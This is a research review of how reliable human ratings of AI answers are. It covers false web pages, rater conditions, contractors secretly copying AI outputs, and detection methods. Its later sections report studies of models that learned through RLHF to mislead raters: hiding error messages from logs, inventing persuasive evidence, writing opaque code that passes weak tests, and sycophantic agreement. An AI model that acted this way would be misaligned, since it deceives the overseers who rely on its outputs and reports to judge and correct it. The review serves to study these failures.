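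A crawl also includes many pages that hardly anyone sees. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). A detector classified about 16% of the sources the tools cited as AI-generated. The researchers note that AI-generated content isn't necessarily low quality, and they did not test whether the cited pages were accurate.

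Some publishers appear to write false pages for AI systems to find. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published millions of articles in 2024 but had few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In an audit by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later that year, four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of their answers and cited Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. NewsGuard had tested only claims that the network was spreading, and some of its questions were worded as if the claim were true, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations mainly to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage for a search to find. If they are right, planted pages are mainly a danger on obscure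 topics, where a rater also has the fewest other sources.

### AI answer tools rely on the same pages

Raters who avoid chatbots will still often see an AI answer when they search. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google placed an AI Overview, a short model-written answer, above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, though an unsupported claim may still be true. The Overviews cited more credible sites than those in the ordinary results beside them, but better sources did little to make the answers more faithful to those sources. A rater therefore has to open the cited page to check whether it contains the claim, rather than rely on the site's reputation.

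Chatbots have particular trouble with recent events. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several versions of Gemini, as well as Grok and ChatGPT, about claims its reporters were investigating. The reporters asked neutrally phrased questions shortly before publishing their own findings. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, though this count doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong. Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos, so they are weak evidence about the effect of false web pages. In one case that did involve false pages, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the Mayor of London, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

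The reporters asked the models again after their fact-checks had appeared. Some models gave the right answer and cited the fact-check, which suggests that a reliable page can fill a data void quickly. Others did not improve. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces instead of their consumer products. OpenAI also pointed out that some questions contained only a link to a social media post, not the image itself. Google said that the tested Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, so the results don't show how the website would have answered before the fact-checks existed.

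A larger test by the company Forum AI covered more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (May 2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, in 35% of answers about foreign policy.

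Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If this is right, strong-looking citations could mislead a rater as a confident tone can. But Forum AI's own model graded the answers, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to review the underlying data, so the result needs independent confirmation.

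Neither test shows whether false pages caused the errors. Experimenters can test this by placing a false passage in a model's context, the text it receives with a question. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using three freely downloadable models and 1,142 questions on facts, common sense and moral judgement. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant text, whether true or false, usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, so the larger drop came from the false information about the question rather than the extra text. It made little difference whether the passage resembled a rumour, a conspiracy theory or a plain statement.

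A model may also use information that it has just called unreliable. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate false notices, such as fake payment demands, and then to act on them. After rating a notice untrustworthy, the models still carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did best, a warning about false information reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7% overall, but also reduced correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%. Human raters who are generally suspicious can likewise reject true statements. The models were directly asked to act, so the figures may overstate how readily they would repeat a doubtful page when asked to check a fact. Fact-checking aids that choose search results for raters face the same risk from false pages.

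### The experiment that is missing

Aslett and colleagues could only observe which results their participants got. To measure how false results affect judgement, researchers have to choose the results themselves. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) had 60 people, most of them university students, judge whether ten medical treatments worked. Each participant judged two treatments without searching. For the other eight, they saw what looked like an ordinary page of ten search results, which the researchers had filled with either eight correct and two incorrect documents or two correct and eight incorrect ones.

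Participants judged whether the evidence on a treatment showed that it "helps", "does not help" or is "inconclusive", so random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. They were right 43% of the time without search results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. Incorrect results had less effect on participants who said they knew more about a treatment. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% if a correct page came first and 59% if the top two pages were wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant.

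The study gives good evidence that false search results can turn a helpful search into a harmful one. Its share of wrong pages was high, but may be realistic for medical questions. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 81% of a major search engine's top results said that a treatment helped, whether or not it did. But the participants chose their judgment of each treatment from a short list of options, while a rater has to judge a model's written answer, which often contains several claims.

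No published experiment appears to have varied the share of false pages in search results for raters of AI output. In such an experiment, paid raters would judge AI answers under their usual time limits and pay. Experts would already have labeled the answers, half of them as false. One group of raters would have no search tool. The others would use one that looked normal but returned a fixed set of pages, with none, two, five or eight of the first ten supporting a falsehood. The researchers would record how often raters accepted false answers, rejected true ones and agreed with each other. If raters accepted more false answers as the share of false pages rose, but their agreement stayed high, the false pages would be causing systematic errors.

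The researchers would need only about 330 judgements of false answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 25% to 35%. They would need somewhat more if each rater judged several answers, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

A further comparison could show whether raters notice copying. One group would see false pages written independently, and another would see the same number of reworded copies of a single false page. If both groups were equally confident, raters would be counting pages without considering where the information came from. Researchers could then use the same pages to test training in lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source.

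## How do working conditions and undisclosed use of AI affect ratings?

Even when a search returns reliable pages, raters need time to read them and enough knowledge to understand them. Many raters say they lack one or both. Some have a chatbot make the judgement without disclosing it, which can make a set of ratings less reliable even though it looks more reliable.

### Short deadlines and unclear instructions

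Developers often hire raters through outsourcing firms or online platforms, and pay varies widely. Nieman Lab described a freelance journalist in California who scores chatbot answers against a rubric for the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks, for about $17 to $20 an hour. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to reveal a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Their pay reportedly exceeds $50 an hour.

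The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

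The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. Some respondents also did other work, such as rating search results. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, so the survey is good evidence that these problems exist at many companies, but the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

Raters interviewed by the Guardian had similar complaints. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarizes the interviews, in which raters described vague instructions, minimal training, unrealistic time limits and medical questions they weren't qualified to judge. SlashGear's writer, who had worked as a rater for several companies, also found the deadlines too short.

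None of these accounts compares ratings with gold labels, so they can't show how many errors the conditions cause. Raters who run out of time add random error if they guess, but systematic error if they choose the answer that sounds more confident. Hosking and colleagues' hurried crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, which fits systematic error, but the researchers didn't test whether more time would have helped.

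Raters can disagree without making mistakes when their instructions are unclear or inconsistent. A Project Lily reviewer said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. If a developer combines ratings made under different versions of the guidelines, the result reflects different standards.

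Project Lily's reviewers check whether ChatGPT answers the question and whether it flatters the user, sounds patronizing or overuses emojis. They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, which Tom's Hardware infers other teams probably check. A reviewer who gives a high score to a pleasant but subtly false reply has therefore followed the instructions. That score could train a model to give similar replies, depending on how OpenAI combines it with the results of any factual checks.

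### Questions outside a rater's expertise

In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions for people who evaluate Gemini's answers through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics, but the new guidelines stated, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had let someone better qualified do the task.

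Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. Google defended the instruction and did not deny it, so TechCrunch's account of the wording is hard to doubt.

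Google's defence is reasonable when raters score each quality separately, since someone without medical training can tell that an answer about a drug is badly formatted. But if the task asks for one overall preference, that person may choose the better-formatted answer even though it gives a dangerous dose. Their choice would look the same in the data as a pharmacist's unless the note stayed with the rating and somebody used it, and Google's published reply doesn't explain what happens to the notes. Using the ratings to measure Gemini rather than train it doesn't help much, because a wrong measurement can lead a developer to prefer the worse of two versions.

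### Contractors removed for using AI

A rater who faces an unfamiliar question and a short deadline may be tempted to ask a chatbot. Developers sometimes provide AI aids for raters and can then measure how the aids affect accuracy, but they can't do this when raters hide their use of AI.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI models. All three said the rules forbade using AI, and two said people had been removed for it. According to one document, some projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

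Another document bars contractors who check other contractors' work from using AI-detection tools, which it calls unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and AI translation. They look for signs such as repetitive words, too many em dashes and unusually fast work, and must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one sign. They must not tell the people they suspect what raised the suspicion, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

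Repetitive words and em dashes can reveal a rater's use of AI only when the task requires writing. A rater who copies an AI's choice between two answers leaves no text to examine, and can wait before clicking to avoid seeming too fast.

Cox granted the contractors anonymity because they weren't allowed to speak to the press, so readers can't check who they are, but other evidence supports the central claim. The documents confirm the ban. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

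The testimony is much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time", but no one in a group of thousands can see what most of the others do. Even an exact count of removals would miss anyone who wasn't caught. It is also unclear how accurate the copied ratings were and whether OpenAI removed them from its data. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's report contains no detailed public reply from OpenAI.

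A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

A single rater who deliberately chooses wrong answers may have little effect on a large dataset as a whole, but the effect on the items that person rated depends on how many others judged them. If an item has only one rater, the wrong choice becomes the label. If five people rate it and each is right 80% of the time, independently, the majority vote is right 94% of the time. Replacing one of them with a saboteur who always picks the worse answer lowers that to 82%, and replacing one with someone who chooses at random lowers it to 90%. A persistent saboteur would be fairly easy to spot because they would keep disagreeing with the other raters,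 but a rater who copies from a good AI would not be.

### How many people use AI for paid online tasks?

The best-known early estimate of AI use among online workers comes from a 2023 study by Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognized AI-written summaries. The study covered only a few dozen workers, so the estimate is rough at best.

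In a follow-up with other colleagues, the same researchers estimated AI use at around 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. In a survey that Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero published in 2025, 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions.

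All these estimates are for writing tasks. Raters who must justify their choice in writing have more reason to consult an AI than raters who only click on the better answer, since a careless rater can click at random even faster. A developer therefore can't use these estimates to determine what share of its own raters copy from an AI, but they do suggest that a ban alone won't stop everyone.

### Why accurate copies can still do harm

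Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that AI-assisted labels are sometimes more accurate than human ones, so a rating copied from an AI may be better than the one the rater would have given. The harm comes from counting several copied ratings as separate opinions.

Suppose that five people rate each item, and some of them copy their answer from an AI. An honest rater is right 80% of the time, and the AI is right 85% of the time. Assume that honest raters make mistakes independently of each other and of the AI, and that all copiers get the same answer from it. The table shows how the results change as more of the five copy.

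| Raters who copy | Majority is right | All five agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 32.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 34.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 43.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 55.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 100% | 15.0% |

When five raters decide by majority vote and one of them copies an AI's answers, the group becomes slightly more accurate, because the AI is more accurate than that rater. If three of them copy the same AI, they always outvote the other two, so the majority is only as accurate as the AI alone. This is less accurate than the majority was when nobody copied, even though each copier's own ratings have improved.

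Copying raises agreement between raters. With five honest raters, about one in a thousand unanimous verdicts is wrong, so a developer could reasonably treat a unanimous verdict as almost certain. With five copiers, every verdict is unanimous and 15% are wrong. A developer who doesn't know about the copying would see excellent agreement and might even use these items to check other raters.

An AI that raters copy may share errors with the model whose answers it is judging, and hiring more raters who copy the same AI won't expose those errors. The developer will also have paid for human judgement and received synthetic data, which it could have produced directly for far less.

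### Detecting copies without gold labels

Most AI detectors look for patterns in writing, so they are of little use when a rating consists of a click. Zhang and colleagues look for patterns in agreement instead. Their method builds on peer prediction, which researchers originally developed to reward honest reporting. Peer prediction scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the right answer.

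The developer first has an AI label the same items and sorts them by its label. Suppose that Ann and Ben are two raters who each mark answers as true or false. Among the items that the AI labelled true, the developer measures how often Ann and Ben agree on the same item. It then measures how often Ann's verdict on one item matches Ben's verdict on a different item in that group, and subtracts the second figure from the first. It does the same for the items that the AI labelled false, and averages the two results, weighted by the size of each group:

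score = share of agreement on the same item − share of agreement on different items with the same AI label

One way to score two raters is to take how often their verdicts match on the same item and subtract how often they match across different items. This prevents lazy raters from scoring well. If Ann and Ben mark everything as true, their verdicts always match in both cases, so they score 0. Comparing only items with the same AI label also prevents raters from scoring well by copying the AI. If both copy it, they give the same verdict on every item with that label and again score 0.

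Suppose there are 200 answers, half of them true. The AI labels 100 as true and 100 as false, and 80 of the labels in each group are correct. Honest raters are also right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest raters agree on an answer when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time.

Among the items that the AI labelled true, an honest rater says "true" for 68% (64% that are true and 4% that are not). Verdicts on two different items therefore match about 56.5% of the time (0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32). The score is 68 − 56.5 = 11.5 points. The other group has the same score. The last column shows the score if the developer ignores the AI's labels and compares across all 200 items.

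| Pair of raters | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items with the same AI label | Score | Score if the AI's labels are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 56.5% | 11.5 | 18 |
| Both copy the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| One honest, one copies | 68% | 68% | 0 | 18 |
| Both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Simple agreement and the version of the method that ignores the AI's labels would both rank the raters who copy the AI highest. Only the full method ranks the honest pair highest, because honest raters notice some of the AI's mistakes and tend to notice the same ones.

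On a longer scale, such as five steps from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", the method must first determine which pairs of ratings count as agreement. A pair counts if raters give the two ratings to the same item more often than chance would predict, again among items with the same AI label.

### Where the method fails

The example assumes that the copiers' AI gives exactly the labels the developer has. But the copiers may use a different model, and even the same model can give different labels when run again. Zhang and colleagues therefore set out what must be true for honest raters to score highest.

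The strongest protection would cover every kind of cheating, including raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's. It requires that the label from a rater who copies AI adds almost no information about the truth, or about another copier's label, beyond what the developer's own AI label provides. The researchers tested this with five models on 3,459 social media comments, which crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. The requirement was generally not met, as labels from two runs of the same model remained linked even after accounting for a third run.

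A weaker requirement is enough if cheats only copy the AI or choose at random, on some or all items. After accounting for the developer's AI label, the labels of two honest raters must be more closely linked than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest rater. This usually held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on comparisons of AI answers, the kind of data developers use for RLHF. The remaining link there was 0.256 between two sets of GPT-4 labels and 0.225 between two people's labels, where 0 means no link.

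The method still worked fairly well in simulations. Zhang and colleagues replaced up to a fifth of the raters with AI copiers and added others who chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. When the copiers used GPT-4 to compare answers, the method separated cheats from the original raters with an average score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple agreement scored 0.65, and a standard method that estimates each rater's error rate from everyone's answers scored 0.68. When the copiers used GPT-3.5, the standard method did better than the new one (0.96 against 0.91). The new method probably did well with GPT-4 despite the failed requirement because there were few copiers, so it would mostly have compared them with honest raters.

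A score of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen cheat ranks below a randomly chosen original rater 85% of the time. Such a ranking could help a developer decide whose work to examine, but would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone. Some original raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they were given difficult items or because they had cheated in the original study.

If a developer doesn't know which AI its raters use, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation with several models and keeping each rater's lowest score. If the raters who copy from AI all use different models, older methods may be enough, because the copiers then agree less closely. The developer also doesn't need an AI label for every item, since labelling half was usually enough to beat the version that ignores AI labels.

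Honest raters become harder to tell from copiers as AI becomes more accurate. In the example above, the score of two honest raters is 2t(1 − t)(2a − 1)², where t is the AI's accuracy and a is the raters' accuracy. With both at 80%, this gives 0.115, or 11.5 points. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, the score falls to 1.4 points, because almost no AI mistakes remain for both raters to notice. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for subjective questions and tasks on which human experts are still the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI becomes much better than people. Their five models were already old by 2026, so the method needs new tests on factual ratings with current models.

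An inaccurate rater can also get a good score. If Ann and Ben rely on the same false web page and the AI does not, they will agree on the false answer more often than the AI's labels would predict, and the method will give them higher scores as a result.

The simulated copiers used the AI for every item, but a real rater may try to answer each question first and use the AI only for those they find hard. This is closer to blended cheating, which the method does not reliably protect against. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting it may require a substantial number of gold labels.

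## Do models trained on human ratings learn to mislead the raters?

If raters approve convincing falsehoods, a model trained on their ratings may produce more of them, making later answers harder to judge. Theory predicts this, and something similar happened to ChatGPT in 2025 after OpenAI trained it partly on feedback from ordinary users. The evidence on paid raters is weaker, because the best-known experiment has serious flaws.

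### Why training can reward a convincing falsehood

Suppose that raters mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and training rewards the model for every answer they approve. Their approval rate depends on the share of answers that are correct (c), the share of correct answers that raters approve (t) and the false positive rate (f):

approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

A model rewarded for raters' approval can increase its reward either by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Raising the share of correct answers to 60% would increase overall approval to 64%. If the share stayed at half but raters approved 60% of the wrong answers because they were more convincing, overall approval would rise to 70%. On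 difficult questions, convincing wording may be easier to learn than the right answers.

Training on human ratings rewards correctness only if raters approve true answers more often than false ones. If raters can't tell the two apart, they approve both at the same rate, and training doesn't favour correct answers. On items contaminated by misleading content, raters may approve false answers more often, and training then favours those answers. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part, because training increases the frequency of whatever kinds of answer raters approve.

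### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this incentive mathematically for raters who can't see everything a model did. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may run hundreds of commands while the rater sees only a log and has to guess from it how well the work went. Ordinary RLHF treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything. Similarly, users who give ChatGPT a thumbs-up after a web search haven't seen the pages the model read.

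The analysis compares the true value of an agent's work with the value that raters estimate. On average:

estimated value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

An agent shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best possible agent's, and also estimate its value to be higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate its work less than they would underestimate the best agent's, but its true value is lower because it has given up useful work to make a good impression.

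Lang and colleagues give a simple example of each. In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install two pieces of software for a graphics card, and the second installation may fail. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. When the log shows no errors, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the second installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the clean log looks better than one with an error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

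In the second example, the agent installs a Python package that produces no message when the installation succeeds. A suspicious rater may take the silence to mean that the agent did nothing. The agent can show that it installed the package by printing a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. Training then favours printing the long log, a behaviour called overjustification.

The table illustrates both cases with invented values.

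| Agent's behaviour | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hides errors | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Installs the package quietly | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs it with a long log | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Hiding errors and printing a long log both lower the true value, but both raise the estimated value, so training selects them.

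Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the agent that ratings favour is not truly the best, and the truly best agent is not tied with it in the ratings, then the favoured agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation, because an agent with a higher estimated value but a lower true value than the best agent must be overestimated more or underestimated less.

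The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to raters, and that raters choose between two pieces of work according to the value they estimate for each, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the agent with the highest estimated value. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem doesn't predict how often the highest-rated agent will differ from the best one, or by how much.

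However, it does not require the rater's beliefs to be reasonable, so it also covers a rater who got a false belief from a web page. The two examples show why making raters more suspicious in general is a poor remedy, since a trusting rater rewards the model for hiding things and a suspicious rater rewards it for giving proof that isn't needed.

Training could in principle correct for what raters believed. Ordinary RLHF produced the best behaviour in none of four simulated cases, while a version given the rater's beliefs produced it in three. In practice, a developer would have to work out those beliefs, which differ from person to person. Even knowing them perfectly may not be enough, because some ratings fit both a safe goal and a harmful one.

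### An experiment with raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested the prediction by comparing how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The study used one reading task and one programming task, with 250 questions each.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing website Upwork, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The gold labels came from several people who had read the passage without a time limit.

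In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues did not train the models on these people's ratings. For the reading task, they used two reward models. One was trained on the judgements of evaluators in an earlier study, who had no time limit. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

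| Task and source of the reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluators' judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, the share of the models' outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct hardly changed. With the first reward model, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates, the share of wrong answers that people approved, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase in those rates.

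Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540). Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's output (71% to 90% of them, depending on the reward used in training).

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the mistake easy to notice. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one.

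As a check, the researchers trained models on the gold labels. These models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The reward model that never saw the story

The rewards in the reading task had a larger flaw than the paper revealed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each had only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

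The model in training didn't see enough of the passage either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, it said no for about 86–88% of them. The model in training therefore had to guess most answers, and more persuasive wording was almost the only way to earn a higher reward. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

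They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The 49% figure is somewhat uncertain, because a training curve in their appendix begins at 36% and ends at 70%.

This rerun doesn't settle how training affects raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The corrected model was right more often, but its remaining mistakes could have been harder to spot. The rerun also left out the programming task and the version based on evaluators' judgements. For the programming task, the original code had shortened roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

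They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text, but another of their results shows that it can't be the whole cause. When they gave the newer model shortened passages again and withheld the passage from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern did not return. The older model, or the fact that it answered without reasoning first, may also have contributed.

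Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes. They noted that judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the whole passage either, though those judges had other help in assessing the arguments. They also argued that shortening long texts is common in training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

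This criticism does not affect the measurements of human error, since real people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But for the reading task, the experiment does not show that standard RLHF causes this, because a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the truth. That setup is unusual for a reading task, but it resembles training on contaminated items, where the raters' own sources are wrong.

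The programming result is more reliable because the model received most of the problems in full, but the reward in that experiment did not use human ratings. All the models were small and are now old, so the increases in the table are poor estimates of what training does to a current model.

### Do paid raters reward agreement?

A model may also earn approval through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether crowdworkers reward it. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers.

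Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether raters prefer a truthful reply to one that agrees with a user's mistake. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they wrote two replies to a user who believed it. One corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's belief, so those who preferred the false reply probably did so because its argument convinced them, rather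 than because it confirmed their own views.

The false replies were unusually strong, since the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts using a reward model. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human ratings, scored the false reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored the false reply higher than a correction with an explanation much less often, though still 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. A true answer may therefore need an explanation to score higher than a well-argued false one.

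Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but selecting answers with the reward model from that training reduced others. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

A larger analysis suggests that the preference for agreement depends on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF with users' votes on Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In one test, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 items.

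The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other. In the remaining comparisons, the two were equally agreeable. The last column gives the gap for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, where agreement would usually be inappropriate.

| Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
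|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Users (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers and users look similar overall, but users favoured agreement far more when the claim was invalid. When the stakes for the user were high, crowdworkers' preference for agreement shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points, while Chatbot Arena users' preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3. The datasets contain different questions and instructions, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results contradict the idea that people in general reward flattery, and they are a reason not to substitute users' votes for paid ratings.

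A weak preference for agreement can still matter, because training may amplify it. Rewarding agreement, even when it is appropriate, may teach a model to agree in general. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment with a small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that scoring guidelines that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than guidelines that downplayed them.

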